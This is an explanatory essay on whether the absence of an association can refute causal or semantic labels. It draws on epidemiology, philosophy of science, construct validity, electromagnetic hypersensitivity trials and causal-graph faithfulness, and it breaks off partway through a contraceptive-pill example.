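# Can the absence of an association refute a causal or semantic label?

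## The inference and the assumptions it needs

Doctors, regulators and AI researchers give classes of things names that imply claims, such as a drug's "side effect", a "carcinogen", or a "deception feature" inside a language model. One common way to check such a name is to look for an association, which is a difference between classes in how often an outcome occurs or how high it is. Suppose a drug's leaflet lists muscle pain as a side effect, but in a trial 10 of every 100 patients report muscle pain on the drug and 10 of every 100 report it on a placebo, a dummy pill. The leaflet may be wrong, but the two percentages alone don't settle whether it is. There has been a real dispute of this kind over statins, a family of drugs that lower cholesterol.

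### Terms

For a yes-or-no outcome, researchers usually express the association as a risk ratio, which is the risk in one class divided by the risk in the comparison class. A ratio of 1 means no association. In *The Environment and Disease*, a 1965 address, the medical statistician Austin Bradford Hill used an example from John Snow's work on the London cholera epidemic of 1854. There were 71 deaths per 10,000 houses among those with grossly polluted water from one company, and 5 per 10,000 among those with sewage-free water from its rival. The ratio is about 14, but the difference is only 66 deaths per 10,000 houses, or less than one per hundred. Hill thought ratios were more informative about causes and differences more useful for counting the deaths at stake. Anyone who reports that an association is missing needs to say whether they measured it as a ratio or a difference, as well as how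 large it was.

A study observes a sample, so its risk ratio is an estimate. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated studies. If the muscle-pain trial had 100 patients in each group, and 10 in each reported pain, the risk ratio is 1.00 and the interval runs from 0.44 to 2.30. A drug that doubled the risk could produce that result. With 5,000 patients in each group and 500 reports of pain in each, the ratio is still 1.00, but the interval runs from 0.89 to 1.12. (The usual formula takes the standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm as $\sqrt{1/a - 1/n_1 + 1/b - 1/n_2}$, where $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of patients with pain and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the group sizes, and goes 1.96 standard errors in each direction.) Both trials give a null result, meaning one that shows no clear association, but only the larger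 trial's interval excludes a doubled risk.

*Assessing causality in epidemiology* (Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues, 2020) describes a causal effect as the difference between what happened to an exposed person and what would have happened to the same person without the exposure. Nobody can observe the second outcome, so researchers compare groups instead. The comparison is fair only if the groups would have had the same risk under the same treatment. A randomised trial achieves this on average by letting chance decide who gets the drug and who gets the placebo. When exposure isn't randomly assigned, a third factor can create an association or hide one.

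A causal label is a name that implies that a class, or whatever defines it, produces an outcome. "Side effect" is a causal label. If 15 of 100 patients on a drug have muscle pain, and only 10 of the same 100 would have had it without the drug, the drug accounts for the other 5. Phillips and Goodman (2006), in *Causal criteria and counterfactuals; nothing more (or less) than scientific common sense*, argue that practically everyone in epidemiology who uses causal words means that the disease would not have occurred without the exposure.

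A semantic label names what a class is about or what a measurement measures. Suppose engineers find a signal inside a language model and name it a "deception feature". If the signal is active in 40 of 100 deceptive answers and 40 of 100 honest ones, there is reason to doubt the name, even though nobody claimed that the signal causes deception.

### The argument in full

The reasoning from a missing association to a false label has this form:

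1. If the label is true and the auxiliary assumptions hold, an association of at least size *r* will appear.
2. The data exclude an association of size *r* or larger.
3. Therefore the label is false, or at least one auxiliary assumption is false.

In symbols, $L$ is the label, $A_1$ to $A_n$ are the auxiliary assumptions and $RR$ is the risk ratio. The premises are $(L \land A_1 \land \dots \land A_n) \rightarrow RR \geq r$ and $RR < r$, and the conclusion is $\neg L \lor \neg A_1 \lor \dots \lor \neg A_n$. This form of inference, *modus tollens*, is valid. *Replication, falsification, and the crisis of confidence in social psychology* contrasts it with the invalid inference that a theory is true because an observation it predicted occurred. Many other things could have led to the same observation.

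An auxiliary assumption is anything besides the label that the prediction needs. The leaflet's prediction needs several: the patients swallowed their pills, the questionnaire detected the kind of pain the drug causes, the trial lasted long enough, and its organisers did not first exclude everyone who had already had pain on the drug. It also needs an assumption about causes, which statisticians call faithfulness. Here, that means the drug does not relieve pain in some patients exactly as often as it causes pain in others. A critic of the leaflet must defend each of these assumptions separately to get from the third line to "the label is false".

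The value of *r* has to come from the label, and whether a trial can refute the label depends heavily on that value. If the leaflet means that the drug gives muscle pain to an extra 5 patients in 100, then against a background of 10 in 100 it predicts a risk ratio of 1.5. The trial with 5,000 patients a side excludes that ratio, because the upper end of its interval is 1.12, but the trial with 100 a side does not. If the leaflet means one extra patient in 1,000, it predicts a ratio of 1.01, which neither trial excludes.

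Even a clear statistical exclusion can be wrong. If the true ratio were 1.5 or more, a 95% interval would fall entirely below 1.5 in at most about one study in forty. This risk is small, but it means the second premise is always less certain than the logic of the argument.

People often shorten the inference to "no association, so no cause." This form is invalid because it omits a false premise, that every cause produces an association in every study that looks for one. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, explain causation with a light switch, which works only together with a power supply, good wiring and a working bulb. In a building that has lost power in a storm, the position of the switch has no association with the light. The switch is still a cause of the light in every building that has power, so a survey of houses without power is a poor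 way to find out whether switches turn on lights.

A missing association can still be evidence against a causal explanation, as in a case Rothman and Greenland describe. Women who took replacement oestrogen had a considerably higher risk of endometrial cancer, a cancer of the lining of the womb. Horwitz and Feinstein proposed that oestrogen caused bleeding, which sent women to a doctor, who found cancers that would otherwise have come to light later. On this explanation, oestrogen did not cause the extra cancers, and women who had used it only briefly should have shown the greatest risk, because the bleeding starts soon after the treatment does. But the association was the same in short-term and long-term users. Rothman and Greenland conclude that this finding refuted Horwitz and Feinstein's explanation for all but a small fraction of the cases.

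The example is a little less clear-cut than they suggest. By their own account, the causal theory predicted that risk would tend to rise with the dose, frequency and duration of use, and a flat result across durations does not support that prediction either. But the causal theory also made other predictions, and "tend to" allows for some exceptions, whereas the detection theory depended almost entirely on one predicted difference between two groups of women.

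A missing association can even count in favour of a causal label. Hill recalled his own study of Lancashire cotton mills, where workers in the dusty cardrooms had over three times as much respiratory illness as other mill workers, but no more illness of other kinds. If the cardroom workers had simply been frailer or more willing to stay at home, they should have had more of the other illnesses too.

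### Hill's viewpoints

Epidemiologists usually start from that same 1965 address when they discuss whether an association is causal. Hill listed nine aspects of an association to consider: its strength, its consistency across studies, its specificity, the order of events in time, a gradient between dose and response, biological plausibility, coherence with other knowledge, experiment, and analogy. He wrote that none of the nine could bring "indisputable evidence for or against the cause-and-effect hypothesis" and that none was a *sine qua non*, an indispensable condition.

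Hill's nine viewpoints are all ways of studying an association that somebody has already observed. He posed his question for cases where the observations show a clear-cut association beyond what chance would explain, a condition that Phillips and Goodman call his often-overlooked preamble. He did not say that a cause needs no association. The list therefore gives no procedure for cases without such an association, and it is a misuse of the list to conclude that there is no cause because little was found under any of the nine headings.

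Hill warned against dismissing a cause because the association looks slight, since relatively few people who carry the meningococcus fall ill with meningococcal meningitis. He also complained that "far too often we deduce 'no difference' from 'no significant difference'". Thirty years later, the statisticians Altman and Bland (1995) were still objecting to calling trials that find no significant difference "negative", because the word wrongly implies that the trial has shown there is no difference.

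Hill's sentence about the *sine qua non* seems to need an exception for temporality, because a cause has to come before its effect. *Causal Inference in Non-Allergic Asthma Associated with Obesity*, a 2026 review, adds the words "except temporality" when it reports the sentence, which is a sensible correction but not Hill's wording.

### Popper and Duhem

The philosopher Karl Popper held that no number of favourable observations can establish a theory, but one unfavourable observation can refute it. Carol Buck recommended his philosophy to epidemiologists in 1975, and several colleagues replied. In *Against Popperized epidemiology*, Jacobsen (1976) argued that earlier philosophers had already advocated the most constructive parts of Popper's thought, and that epidemiologists had used them without giving up induction (reasoning from observed cases to general claims). Jacobsen also argued that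 Popper's contempt for induction would do the field particular harm. The dispute continued in a leading article by Karhausen (1995), whose opposition to Popper's approach is clear from the title, *The Poverty of Popperian Epidemiology*. More recently, *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism* (Norton, 2024) concludes that Popper's project was bound to fail because science cannot do without induction.

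The critics have the better case on null results because of the second premise. No sample strictly contradicts any risk ratio. If the drug raises the risk by half, 500 reports of pain in each group is a very unlikely outcome, but a possible one. Treating that outcome as excluded is an inductive step, and the refutation depends on it. Popper's requirement that a label have consequences that could turn out false still stands. Rothman and Greenland point out that a hypothesis as vague as "smoking causes cardiovascular disease" has only vague consequences, which is why epidemiologists usually test its negation, the hypothesis of no effect. An association can refute that negation, provided that no bias produced it. When no association appears, the negation has survived a test, but this falls short of showing that the original hypothesis is false.

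Refutation faces a second difficulty, which does not depend on statistics. The physicist Pierre Duhem, quoted in *Falsification and experimental psychology*, observed that an experiment "can never condemn an isolated hypothesis, but only a whole theoretical group". A failed prediction shows that something in the group is false without showing what. In a psychology experiment, the problem might be the theory, the software that displays the pictures, or the way the experimenters recruited their subjects. This is why the conclusion of the argument above contains an "or". Phillips and Goodman restate the problem for epidemiology, where every study of a causal claim also tests many claims about its own methods, such as that the instruments measure what they should.

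Duhem's problem does not make every premise equally suspect. Popper answered that an experiment falsifies the whole system, and that researchers can then use methodological and rational considerations to find the faulty part. In practice, this means testing the auxiliary assumptions one at a time or making them differ between studies. *Causal inference*, an epidemiology methods article, recommends triangulation, which means using several approaches whose likely biases are unrelated. For example, three large trials of the muscle-pain drug might use different designs. In one, patients keep a daily pain diary; in another, all the patients are new to the drug; and in the third, each patient takes the drug and placebo in alternate months. If all three exclude a risk ratio of 1.5, a defender of the leaflet has to assume that three unrelated faults each hid the same effect, which is possible but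 no longer reasonable to assume.

Phillips and Goodman doubt that epidemiologists test their assumptions enough. They complain that researchers seldom repeat a study with better instruments, and that when a validation study finds substantial measurement error, researchers almost never incorporate the result into the main analysis. New studies also tend to use new statistical models, so too much changes at once to tell which assumption made the difference. Null results that all depend on the same untested assumption are weaker evidence than their number suggests.

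### Missing evidence and evidence of absence

Kundi (2006), in *Causality and the Interpretation of Epidemiologic Evidence*, complained that people misread a lack of evidence for causation as evidence that there is no causation, and that interested parties exploit the confusion. He quoted three statements from the literature. The mildest, that there was no "consistent or convincing evidence" that radiofrequency exposure harms health, mainly reports a gap in knowledge. The second was that weighing the studies can only lead to the conclusion that PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, have no causal relationship with any form of cancer. The strongest was that an analysis with Hill's criteria "confirms that there is no causal relationship" between diesel exhaust and multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. Kundi replied that Hill's criteria could confirm this only by showing that the exposure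 began after the disease. Even that would not rule out causation in general because, as Rothman and Greenland note, the wrong order of events rules out the exposure as a cause only in the cases where that order was observed.

The absence of an association can still count against a causal label. Kundi himself says that confidence in a cause should fall if an intervention changes a population's exposure but the disease stays as frequent as before. He also usefully requires anyone who raises a possible bias to work out how it would have affected the result. He applies this rule mainly to critics who try to explain an association away, but it also applies to people defending a label. For example, a manufacturer who defends a predicted risk ratio of 1.5 against an interval with an upper limit of 1.12 can't just say that patients in the trial may have skipped their pills. The manufacturer would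 have to show that enough patients skipped enough pills to account for the difference.

A defender of the leaflet can challenge four assumptions. The prediction may be wrong, because "side effect" never implied an extra 5 patients in 100. The causal structure may mask a real effect, for example if the drug eased pain in some patients and caused it in others. The measurement may have missed the pain or misclassified the patients. And the study may be too imprecise to exclude the effect, as it was with 100 patients in each group.

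## What a label predicts

The claim that a drug causes muscle pain can mean at least three things. It can mean that the drug has given muscle pain to at least one person. It can mean that the drug raises the average risk, so that more patients have pain with it than would have it without. Or it can mean that a particular patient would not have had the pain without the drug. The wording of a label seldom shows which one its user means. A patient who asks whether a drug "can" cause pain wants to know if it ever happens, a health service choosing what to prescribe needs to know the average effect, and a court hearing a claim for damages has to decide whether the drug caused the claimant's pain.

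A risk ratio of 1 contradicts only the claim about the average, even in an ideal study with no bias and enough patients to rule out chance.

### Opposite effects in different people

Suppose a population is made up as follows:

| Share of the population | With the exposure | Without the exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Die | Survive |
| 10% | Survive | Die |
| 80% | Survive | Survive |

Suppose an exposure kills 10% of people, who would have lived without it, and saves another 10%, who would have died without it. The other 80% live either way. An ideal randomised trial would show a 10% risk of death in each group and a risk ratio of 1, even though the exposure caused every death in the exposed group.

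"No effect" can refer to two different hypotheses. The sharp null is that the exposure makes no difference to anyone, so $Y_i(1) = Y_i(0)$ for every person $i$, where $Y_i(1)$ is the person's outcome with the exposure and $Y_i(0)$ is the outcome without it. The average null is only that the differences $Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$ average out to zero. The sharp null implies the average null, but the reverse does not hold. In the example, the average null is true even though the exposure changes the outcome for a fifth of the population.

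A little algebra shows how much harm a null result can hide. Let $c$ be the share of people who die only with the exposure, $p$ the share who die only without it, and $d$ the share who die either way. The risk with the exposure is $R_1 = c + d$ and the risk without it is $R_0 = p + d$, so

$$R_1 - R_0 = c - p.$$

A trial measures $R_1$ and $R_0$, which fixes the difference between $c$ and $p$ but not the size of either. The value of $c$ can lie anywhere between $\max(0, R_1 - R_0)$ and $\min(R_1, 1 - R_0)$. If the risk is 10% in both groups, the exposure may have killed up to 10% of the people who had it, or nobody, but if the risk is 0.1% in both, it killed at most one in a thousand. A null result for a rare outcome therefore limits hidden harm to a small share of people, but doesn't rule it out.

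Extra information can narrow the range. If the exposure never prevents the outcome, $p$ is zero, and equal risks then mean that $c$ is zero too. Assuming that the exposure never prevents the outcome is reasonable for some poisons but doubtful for most drugs. Researchers can also look at subgroups. If half the population are women, and the exposure kills only women and saves only men, the risk for women is 20% with the exposure and 0% without it, and the reverse for men. For a passing symptom such as a headache, researchers can expose the same person many times, which is impossible when the outcome is death.

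It would be a coincidence if harms and benefits balanced exactly. But a real trial has a confidence interval of some width, so they only have to balance roughly for the result to look null. (The same can happen inside one person, if an exposure raises the risk by one route and lowers it by another.)

### Etiologic and excess fractions

The claim about a single patient needs a different quantity. Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, complained that textbooks used one name for several quantities. The etiologic fraction is the share of cases in which the exposure played a causal role, including cases that it only made happen earlier. The excess fraction is the share of cases that would not have occurred by the end of the study without the exposure. Researchers usually calculate the excess fraction as $(R_1 - R_0)/R_1$.

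In the example with three kinds of people, the etiologic fraction among the exposed is 100%, because the exposure caused all their deaths. The formula for the excess fraction gives $(10\% - 10\%)/10\% = 0\%$, because it subtracts the lives the exposure saved. If we instead count excess cases individually, as people who would have lived without the exposure, all the deaths are excess deaths too. Greenland and Robins did not face this discrepancy because their main model leaves out exposures that prevent disease.

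Their own examples show that the two fractions can differ without any prevention. As far as anyone knows, rabies killed every American born in 1860 who developed the overt disease, so the etiologic fraction is 1. But if researchers count deaths over 120 years from infection, the excess fraction is zero, because everyone in that generation would have died by then anyway. The risk of death is 100% with or without rabies, so the risk ratio is 1. Nobody would conclude that rabies is harmless, because the label "fatal disease" is about how soon people die, and this comparison only measures whether they died.

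In a less extreme example, soldiers are exposed to radiation in a nuclear weapons test. Over 20 years, 24 of them develop leukaemia, and 18 would have done so without the radiation. The excess fraction is 6/24, or 25%. If the radiation caused mutations in six men and did nothing to the rest, the etiologic fraction is also 25%. But if the radiation made leukaemia appear five years early in everyone who was going to get it, it contributed to all 24 cases, and the etiologic fraction is 100%. The data are the same under both theories, so a larger study would not distinguish them, as Greenland and Robins point out. Under a law that pays compensation when the probability of causation exceeds 50%, all 24 men would receive money on the early-onset theory and none would on the mutation theory.

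A risk ratio of 1 is compatible with the claim that the exposure caused a plaintiff's illness, but it doesn't support that claim, so the plaintiff needs another kind of evidence. Such evidence sometimes exists. Greenland and Robins imagine a soldier who is killed by machine-gun fire ten seconds before a shell lands in his trench. The shell would have killed him anyway, so a comparison of death rates would show almost no difference, but his wound shows that a bullet killed him.

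### Component causes

An exposure can also have no effect on anyone in one population and a large effect in another. In the model that Rothman and Greenland illustrate with their light switch, a sufficient cause is a set of conditions that together inevitably produce the disease, and each condition in the set is a component cause. The strength of a component cause's effect on the frequency of disease depends on how common the other conditions in its set are.

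In their farming example, birds develop yellow shanks only if they belong to certain strains and eat yellow corn. A farmer who keeps several strains and feeds them all yellow corn will think the trait is genetic. A farmer who keeps only the susceptible strain, and feeds some birds yellow corn and others white, will think the corn causes it. It follows that a third farmer, whose birds all lack the genes, could compare yellow and white corn for years and find no difference. The sharp null is true for those birds, even though yellow corn is a cause of yellow shanks in susceptible strains.

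The same thing happens with the gene for phenylketonuria, which can lead to severe intellectual disability, but only if the diet contains more than a certain amount of phenylalanine, an amino acid. Greenland and Robins note that in a population where everyone eats very little of it, both the etiologic fraction and the excess fraction for the gene approach zero. Partner causes can also change the size of an association without removing it. In an invented dataset on active tuberculosis from Shimonovich and colleagues, the risk ratio for overcrowding among non-drinkers is 3.5 in one population and 2.0 in another, because the unmeasured partner causes are not equally common in the two.

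A label that means "this can cause the outcome in some conditions" is therefore very hard to refute, because its defender can always reply that the partners were missing from the study. This reply is reasonable for phenylketonuria, because doctors know what the partner is and can show that the disability appears when it is present. If the defender can't name the partner or say where to look for it, the label makes no prediction that a study could check.

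### Semantic labels

Nobody can observe a person's intelligence or anxiety directly and compare it with a test score, so a semantic label has to be tested indirectly. In 1955 the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl gave what became the classic account of how to do this. They called the hidden quality a construct. A construct gets its meaning from a network of laws that connect it to other constructs and to things people can observe, and those laws yield predictions about test scores. For example, a scale that measures attitudes to the church should give different scores to church members and people who never attend. It did, and Cronbach and Meehl thought that failing to find this difference would have seriously challenged the scale. They did not want a perfect match between scores and attendance, because the scale was meant to measure an attitude.

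When a prediction of this kind fails, they allowed three readings:

- The test does not measure the construct.
- The theory that produced the prediction is wrong.
- The study was a poor test of the prediction.

This is Duhem's problem again. Cronbach and Meehl advised investigators who can point to a specific fault in the study to run a better one. Whether to blame the test or the theory, they said, depends on how much other evidence supports each. Their example was a psychoanalytic theory that linked paranoia to repressed homosexuality. If paranoid patients show no more of the supposed signs of homosexuality in an inkblot test than other patients do, either the signs or the theory could be at fault, and the result shows only that the connection between them is unreliable.

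The same missing association can count against a test at one time and against something else later. Psychologists first valued Binet's intelligence scale because its scores tended to agree with teachers' judgements, and they would have discarded it otherwise. Fifty years later, if three teachers complained that a child with an IQ of 135 was stupid, psychologists looked for something that could explain the child's schoolwork or the teachers' opinion, rather than concluding that the test had failed. That was reasonable only because the test had made many other successful predictions by then.

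People who only want to use a test don't have to settle which reading is right. Cronbach and Meehl put the burden of proof on the test and said negative evidence from a proper study should discourage its use until someone resolves the conflict. So a null result can justify no longer using a label in practical decisions before anyone has shown that the label is false.

Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske (1959) made one of the predictions more precise. If two quite different methods measure the same quality, their results should agree (convergent validity). People's scores on a shyness questionnaire, for example, should agree with their friends' ratings of them. Campbell and Fiske also required that a measure not agree too closely with measures of other qualities, so a semantic label can predict that an association will be absent. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, a creativity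 test should not correlate with a test of arithmetical knowledge. Cronbach and Meehl had calculated that a correlation of 0.40 between the two would mean that at least 16% of the reliable variation in the creativity scores (0.40 squared) had nothing to do with creativity.

Denny Borsboom and colleagues objected in 2004 that validity depends on causation, not correlation. On their definition, a test measures an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the test results. For example, a bathroom scale's readings correlate with height because tall people tend to be heavy, but the scale doesn't measure height. Among people who all weigh 70 kilograms, it still measures weight even though its readings correlate with nothing.

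Borsboom and colleagues have the better account of what a semantic label means. On their account, "measures deception" means that deception produces the reading, whether on a questionnaire or inside a language model. A semantic label therefore contains a causal claim, and finding no correlation doesn't by itself refute it, because an opposite effect may cancel the correlation or another factor the cause needs may be absent. Correlations are still the usual evidence, because nobody can directly observe an attribute affecting a test. When an expected correlation doesn't appear, Cronbach and Meehl's three interpretations are still the right ones to consider.

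### Labels true by definition

The absence of an association cannot refute a label that is true by definition. Doctors define tuberculosis as the disease that *Mycobacterium tuberculosis* causes, so Shimonovich and colleagues treat the bacterium as a necessary component of every sufficient cause of tuberculosis. A patient with a chronic cough, fever and weight loss but no bacterium has some other disease. The risk of tuberculosis among people without the bacterium is therefore zero by definition, and a survey that found cases among them would contain diagnostic errors.

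The definition leaves open whether the bacterium makes people ill. The bacterium alone isn't enough, since many people carry a latent infection that becomes active only if their immunity is low. If carriers and non-carriers had coughs, fevers and weight loss equally often, "tuberculosis involves the bacterium" would still be true, but doctors would have little reason to keep the diagnosis.

After a null result, someone can turn a testable label into a definition. If a trial finds that a group of supposedly sensitive people do not react to something, a defender can say that only people who react are truly sensitive. The label is then impossible to refute, but it may apply to nobody.

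### Electromagnetic hypersensitivity

The name "electromagnetic hypersensitivity" describes people who have headaches, poor sleep, fatigue or difficulty concentrating and attribute these symptoms to the fields around phones, masts, Wi-Fi and other electrical equipment. It also implies that the fields cause the symptoms. De Vocht and Röösli (2025), in *Electrohypersensitivity*, trace the condition's rise to the 1980s, when office workers, especially in Scandinavia, reported health problems from working at screens. In surveys since then, the share of people who say they have it has ranged from 1.5% in Sweden in 1997 to 13% in Taiwan in 2007.

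Many people who report sensitivity to electromagnetic fields say they react within minutes, so researchers can test the causal claim in a laboratory. In a blinded provocation study, each volunteer goes through several sessions in random order, some with a real field and some with a sham one, without knowing which is which. If fields cause the symptoms, the volunteers should feel worse in the real sessions. *Does Short-Term Exposure to Mobile Phone Base Station Signals Increase Symptoms* (Eltiti, Wallace and colleagues, 2007) began with an open test, in which 56 people who reported sensitivity and 120 controls knew when the signal was on. Twelve of the sensitive group and six controls then withdrew. The rest went on to double-blind tests, in which neither they nor the experimenters knew when it was on. The uneven dropout is a weakness, because the people who left may have been the ones who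 felt worst.

Rubin and colleagues, who reviewed the blinded studies in 2005 and again in 2010, found no robust evidence that the fields trigger the symptoms. The World Health Organization (WHO) later commissioned a larger review. Bosch-Capblanch, Esu and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of radiofrequency electromagnetic fields exposure on human self-reported symptoms*, included 41 experimental studies with 2,874 participants, some from the general population and some who considered themselves sensitive. They expressed each result as a standardised mean difference, which is the difference in average symptom scores between real and sham exposure, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. A positive number means more symptoms with the real field. The German radiation protection office later summarised the review in BfS's *Spotlight on “The effects of radiofrequency electromagnetic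 fields exposure on human self-reported symptoms”* (2024), which counts 40 studies after a published correction. It gives these results for people who considered themselves sensitive:

| Symptom and exposure | Studies | Difference (95% interval) | Certainty of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headache, field at the head | 3 | −0.16 (−0.38 to 0.06) | Moderate |
| Headache, whole body | 1 | 0.11 (−0.29 to 0.52) | Moderate |
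| Combined symptoms, field at the head | 2 | 0.05 (−0.58 to 0.68) | Very low |
| Combined symptoms, whole body | 3 | −0.19 (−0.46 to 0.07) | High |

All four intervals include zero, but they exclude different effect sizes. The interval for combined symptoms with whole-body exposure has an upper limit of 0.07, so it allows for only a tiny average harm. The interval for combined symptoms with exposure at the head has an upper limit of 0.68, which would be a substantial effect. In *WHO review reports no effect from radiofrequency electromagnetic field exposure on self-reported symptoms* (2024), Australia's radiation regulator, ARPANSA, treated the inclusion of zero as an indication that there is no effect. This is the mistake Hill complained of, although the conclusion may be right.

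The volunteers could not tell when the field was on, either. BfS reports that people who considered themselves sensitive said "on" more often than others did, both when the field was on and when it was off. Someone who says "on" in seven sessions out of ten, regardless of the field, will be right in 70% of the real sessions and 30% of the sham ones, which is no better than guessing.

These averages don't settle whether the sharp null, that the field affects no one, is true. Suppose one volunteer in 20 is sensitive, and the field raises that person's symptom score by one standard deviation. The group average then rises by only 0.05 standard deviations, which lies inside every interval in the table. Bosch-Capblanch and colleagues concede that insensitive volunteers could have masked a real effect in this way, although they found no evidence of a particularly vulnerable subgroup.

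The remedy is to test people one at a time. BfS's *Spotlight on “Exposure perception and symptom reporting in idiopathic environmental intolerance attributed to electromagnetic fields”* (2025) describes an experiment that did this, which Ledent and colleagues designed with sufferers. The volunteers first had an open session to get used to the laboratory, and the researchers adjusted the length of the sessions to each person. Of 47 people who enrolled, 27 remained after the open session and 16 completed all 12 blinded sessions. None of the 16 could tell real exposure from sham, and their symptoms increased no more after one than after the other. But the surer they were that the field had been on, the more symptoms they reported, and this correlation was statistically significant for eight of them.

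Twelve sessions could easily miss a real but imperfect ability to detect the field. If each session had called for a simple guess, a volunteer would have needed ten right answers to beat chance at the usual 5% level. Someone who detected the field well enough to be right 70% of the time would have reached ten only about one time in four. One volunteer was right in most sessions without reaching significance. Three people were significantly more certain of exposure in the sham sessions than in the real ones. Chance would produce about one significant result among 16 people, so three is a little odd. Taken literally, it would mean that the field made these three feel less exposed, which is the opposite of what hypersensitivity predicts. The result would need repeating before anyone relied on it.

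Sufferers and their supporters have raised other objections, which De Vocht and Röösli answer in turn:

- Provocation studies capture only short-term effects. They agree, but reply that many sufferers report exactly such effects. Observational studies of long-term exposure have not found an association either, though that evidence is less certain.
- Each sufferer may react to a different frequency or intensity. Some researchers let the volunteers help choose the exposure, and still found no one who was sensitive.
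- The pressure of the test may drown out the symptoms. Researchers have added practice sessions, and in some cases run the whole trial in people's homes, with the same result.
- People with "real" hypersensitivity refuse to take part. De Vocht and Röösli admit that they cannot solve this one, because nobody has a way to tell real cases from false ones.

The last objection turns the label into a definition. The others are proper challenges to auxiliary assumptions, and researchers met them by changing the design. The strongest reply is that volunteers report symptoms when they know the field is on. These open tests show that the symptoms can occur in the laboratory and that the questionnaires can detect them. When the same people don't know whether the field is on, their reports no longer differ between on and off.

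De Vocht and Röösli are not neutral, since Röösli co-wrote the WHO review and De Vocht is a commissioner of ICNIRP, whose guidelines set exposure limits. Other scientists dispute the reviews as a whole. A letter to the journal that published the 2024 review takes the opposite position in its title, *Available evidence shows adverse symptoms from acute non-thermal RF-EMF exposure*. A broader critique, *The WHO-commissioned systematic reviews on health effects of radiofrequency radiation* (2025), maintains that the reviews provide no assurance of safety. According to ARPANSA (2025), the critics object to the selection of studies, the use of meta-analysis and what they see as bias among the reviewers. In *Methodological limitations in experimental studies on symptom development in individuals*, Schmiedchen, Driessen and Oftedal (2019) examined the quality of the experiments, looking for flaws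 that could have produced false positives as well as false negatives. If the critics are right, there is less evidence against the causal claim than the reviewers say, but that would not be evidence for it. "No assurance of safety" is also a much weaker claim than "these fields cause these headaches".

The evidence counts heavily against the claim that weak fields trigger symptoms within minutes in most people who report this reaction. It is weaker against the claim that anyone reacts this way, and De Vocht and Röösli say science cannot prove that no sensitive person exists. The evidence has little bearing on effects that would take years.

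None of this suggests that the symptoms are imaginary. Pitron, replying to two defenders of a physical explanation, has no doubt that the condition can be severely disabling. The leading alternative explanation for the short-term symptoms is a nocebo effect, in which expecting harm produces real symptoms. In some experiments, people felt ill after researchers falsely told them that a field was on. People who are already unwell may also look for an explanation and settle on the fields.

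In 2004, a working group convened by the WHO in Prague proposed a name without the causal claim, "idiopathic environmental intolerance attributed to electromagnetic fields", where "idiopathic" means "of unknown cause". Rubin and colleagues adopted it in the title of their 2010 review, with the old name in brackets. The new name is clumsy, but a blinded trial cannot refute it, because it means only that people have symptoms and attribute them to electromagnetic fields. Doctors can also help these people without the old name. Cognitive behavioural therapy has benefited some patients who are anxious about exposure. De Vocht and Röösli believe that where authorities pay disability compensation, they base it on how impaired a person is, without deciding what caused the impairment.

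## How a real cause can leave no association

A blinded trial counts against electromagnetic hypersensitivity only if a field that causes headaches also makes them more frequent when it is on. Most causes make their effects more frequent, but some don't, and in those cases a larger sample or better instruments would not always show an association. The assumption that rules out these exceptions is called faithfulness, and causal inference researchers have argued about it since at least the 1990s.

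### Causal graphs

A causal graph is a diagram in which points represent variables and an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. For example, smoking stains people's fingers and gives some smokers lung cancer, so the graph has arrows from smoking to stained fingers and from smoking to cancer, but none between stained fingers and cancer. In the standard theory, the arrows never form a loop.

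The Markov condition connects such a graph to data by requiring each variable to be independent of everything it does not affect, among cases with the same values for its direct causes. People with stained fingers get more lung cancer overall, but among people who smoke equally, the stains should not be associated with cancer. Kennaway (2013), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, sums up the condition as "no correlation without causation". Some philosophers reject the condition as a general rule, and *Should Causal Models always be Markovian?* uses examples from medicine to argue for models that violate it.

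Faithfulness, the converse of the Markov condition, requires variables to be independent only where the graph and the Markov condition imply that they are. Kennaway summarizes it as "no causation without correlation".

Suppose a perfect study finds that an exposure $X$ and an outcome $Y$ are independent, and nothing else affects both. The Markov condition predicts this result if the true graph has no arrow between them. But the result also fits a graph with an arrow from $X$ to $Y$, because under the Markov condition an arrow allows an association without requiring one. A researcher who concludes from the data that $X$ does not cause $Y$ therefore has to assume faithfulness.

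The same data can't confirm the faithfulness assumption because, as *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (2024) notes, testing it requires already knowing something about the graph. Programs that infer causal graphs from data still typically rely on it, according to *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (2025).

Researchers have good reason to start from faithfulness. Evans (2020), in *A sideways look at faithfulness for quantum correlations*, compares it to Occam's razor. If researchers allowed hidden causes between uncorrelated events, they would struggle to decide which of the countless uncorrelated pairs had one. He also repeats the computer scientist Judea Pearl's analogy that someone who sees a picture of a chair does not suppose there are two chairs, one exactly hidden behind the other.

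### The contraceptive pill

The best-known exception comes from a 1976 paper by Hesslow. A contraceptive pill can cause thrombosis, a blood clot in a vessel, but it also prevents pregnancy, which can cause thrombosis too. The graph therefore has an arrow from the pill to thrombosis and a second route through pregnancy.

Suppose the risks over a year are as follows (the figures are invented):

| Group | Cases of thrombosis per 100,000 women |
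|---|---|
| Not on the pill, not pregnant | 10 |
| Not on the pill, pregnant | 30 |
| On the pill, not pregnant | 20 |

Suppose also that the pill prevents every pregnancy and that half the women who don't take it become pregnant. The risk off the pill is then the average of 10 and 30, which is 20. The risk on the pill is also 20, so the risk ratio is 1, even though the pill doubles the risk for a woman who would not have become pregnant without it.

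The pill both raises and lowers the same woman's risk, unlike the exposure in the earlier example, which killed some people and saved others. The pill directly adds 10 per 100,000 to her risk and removes whatever risk a pregnancy would have added.

The balance depends on how many women off the pill become pregnant:

| Pregnant among women off the pill | Risk off the pill, per 100,000 | Risk ratio for the pill |
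|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 | 1.67 |
| 30% | 16 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 20 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 26 | 0.77 |

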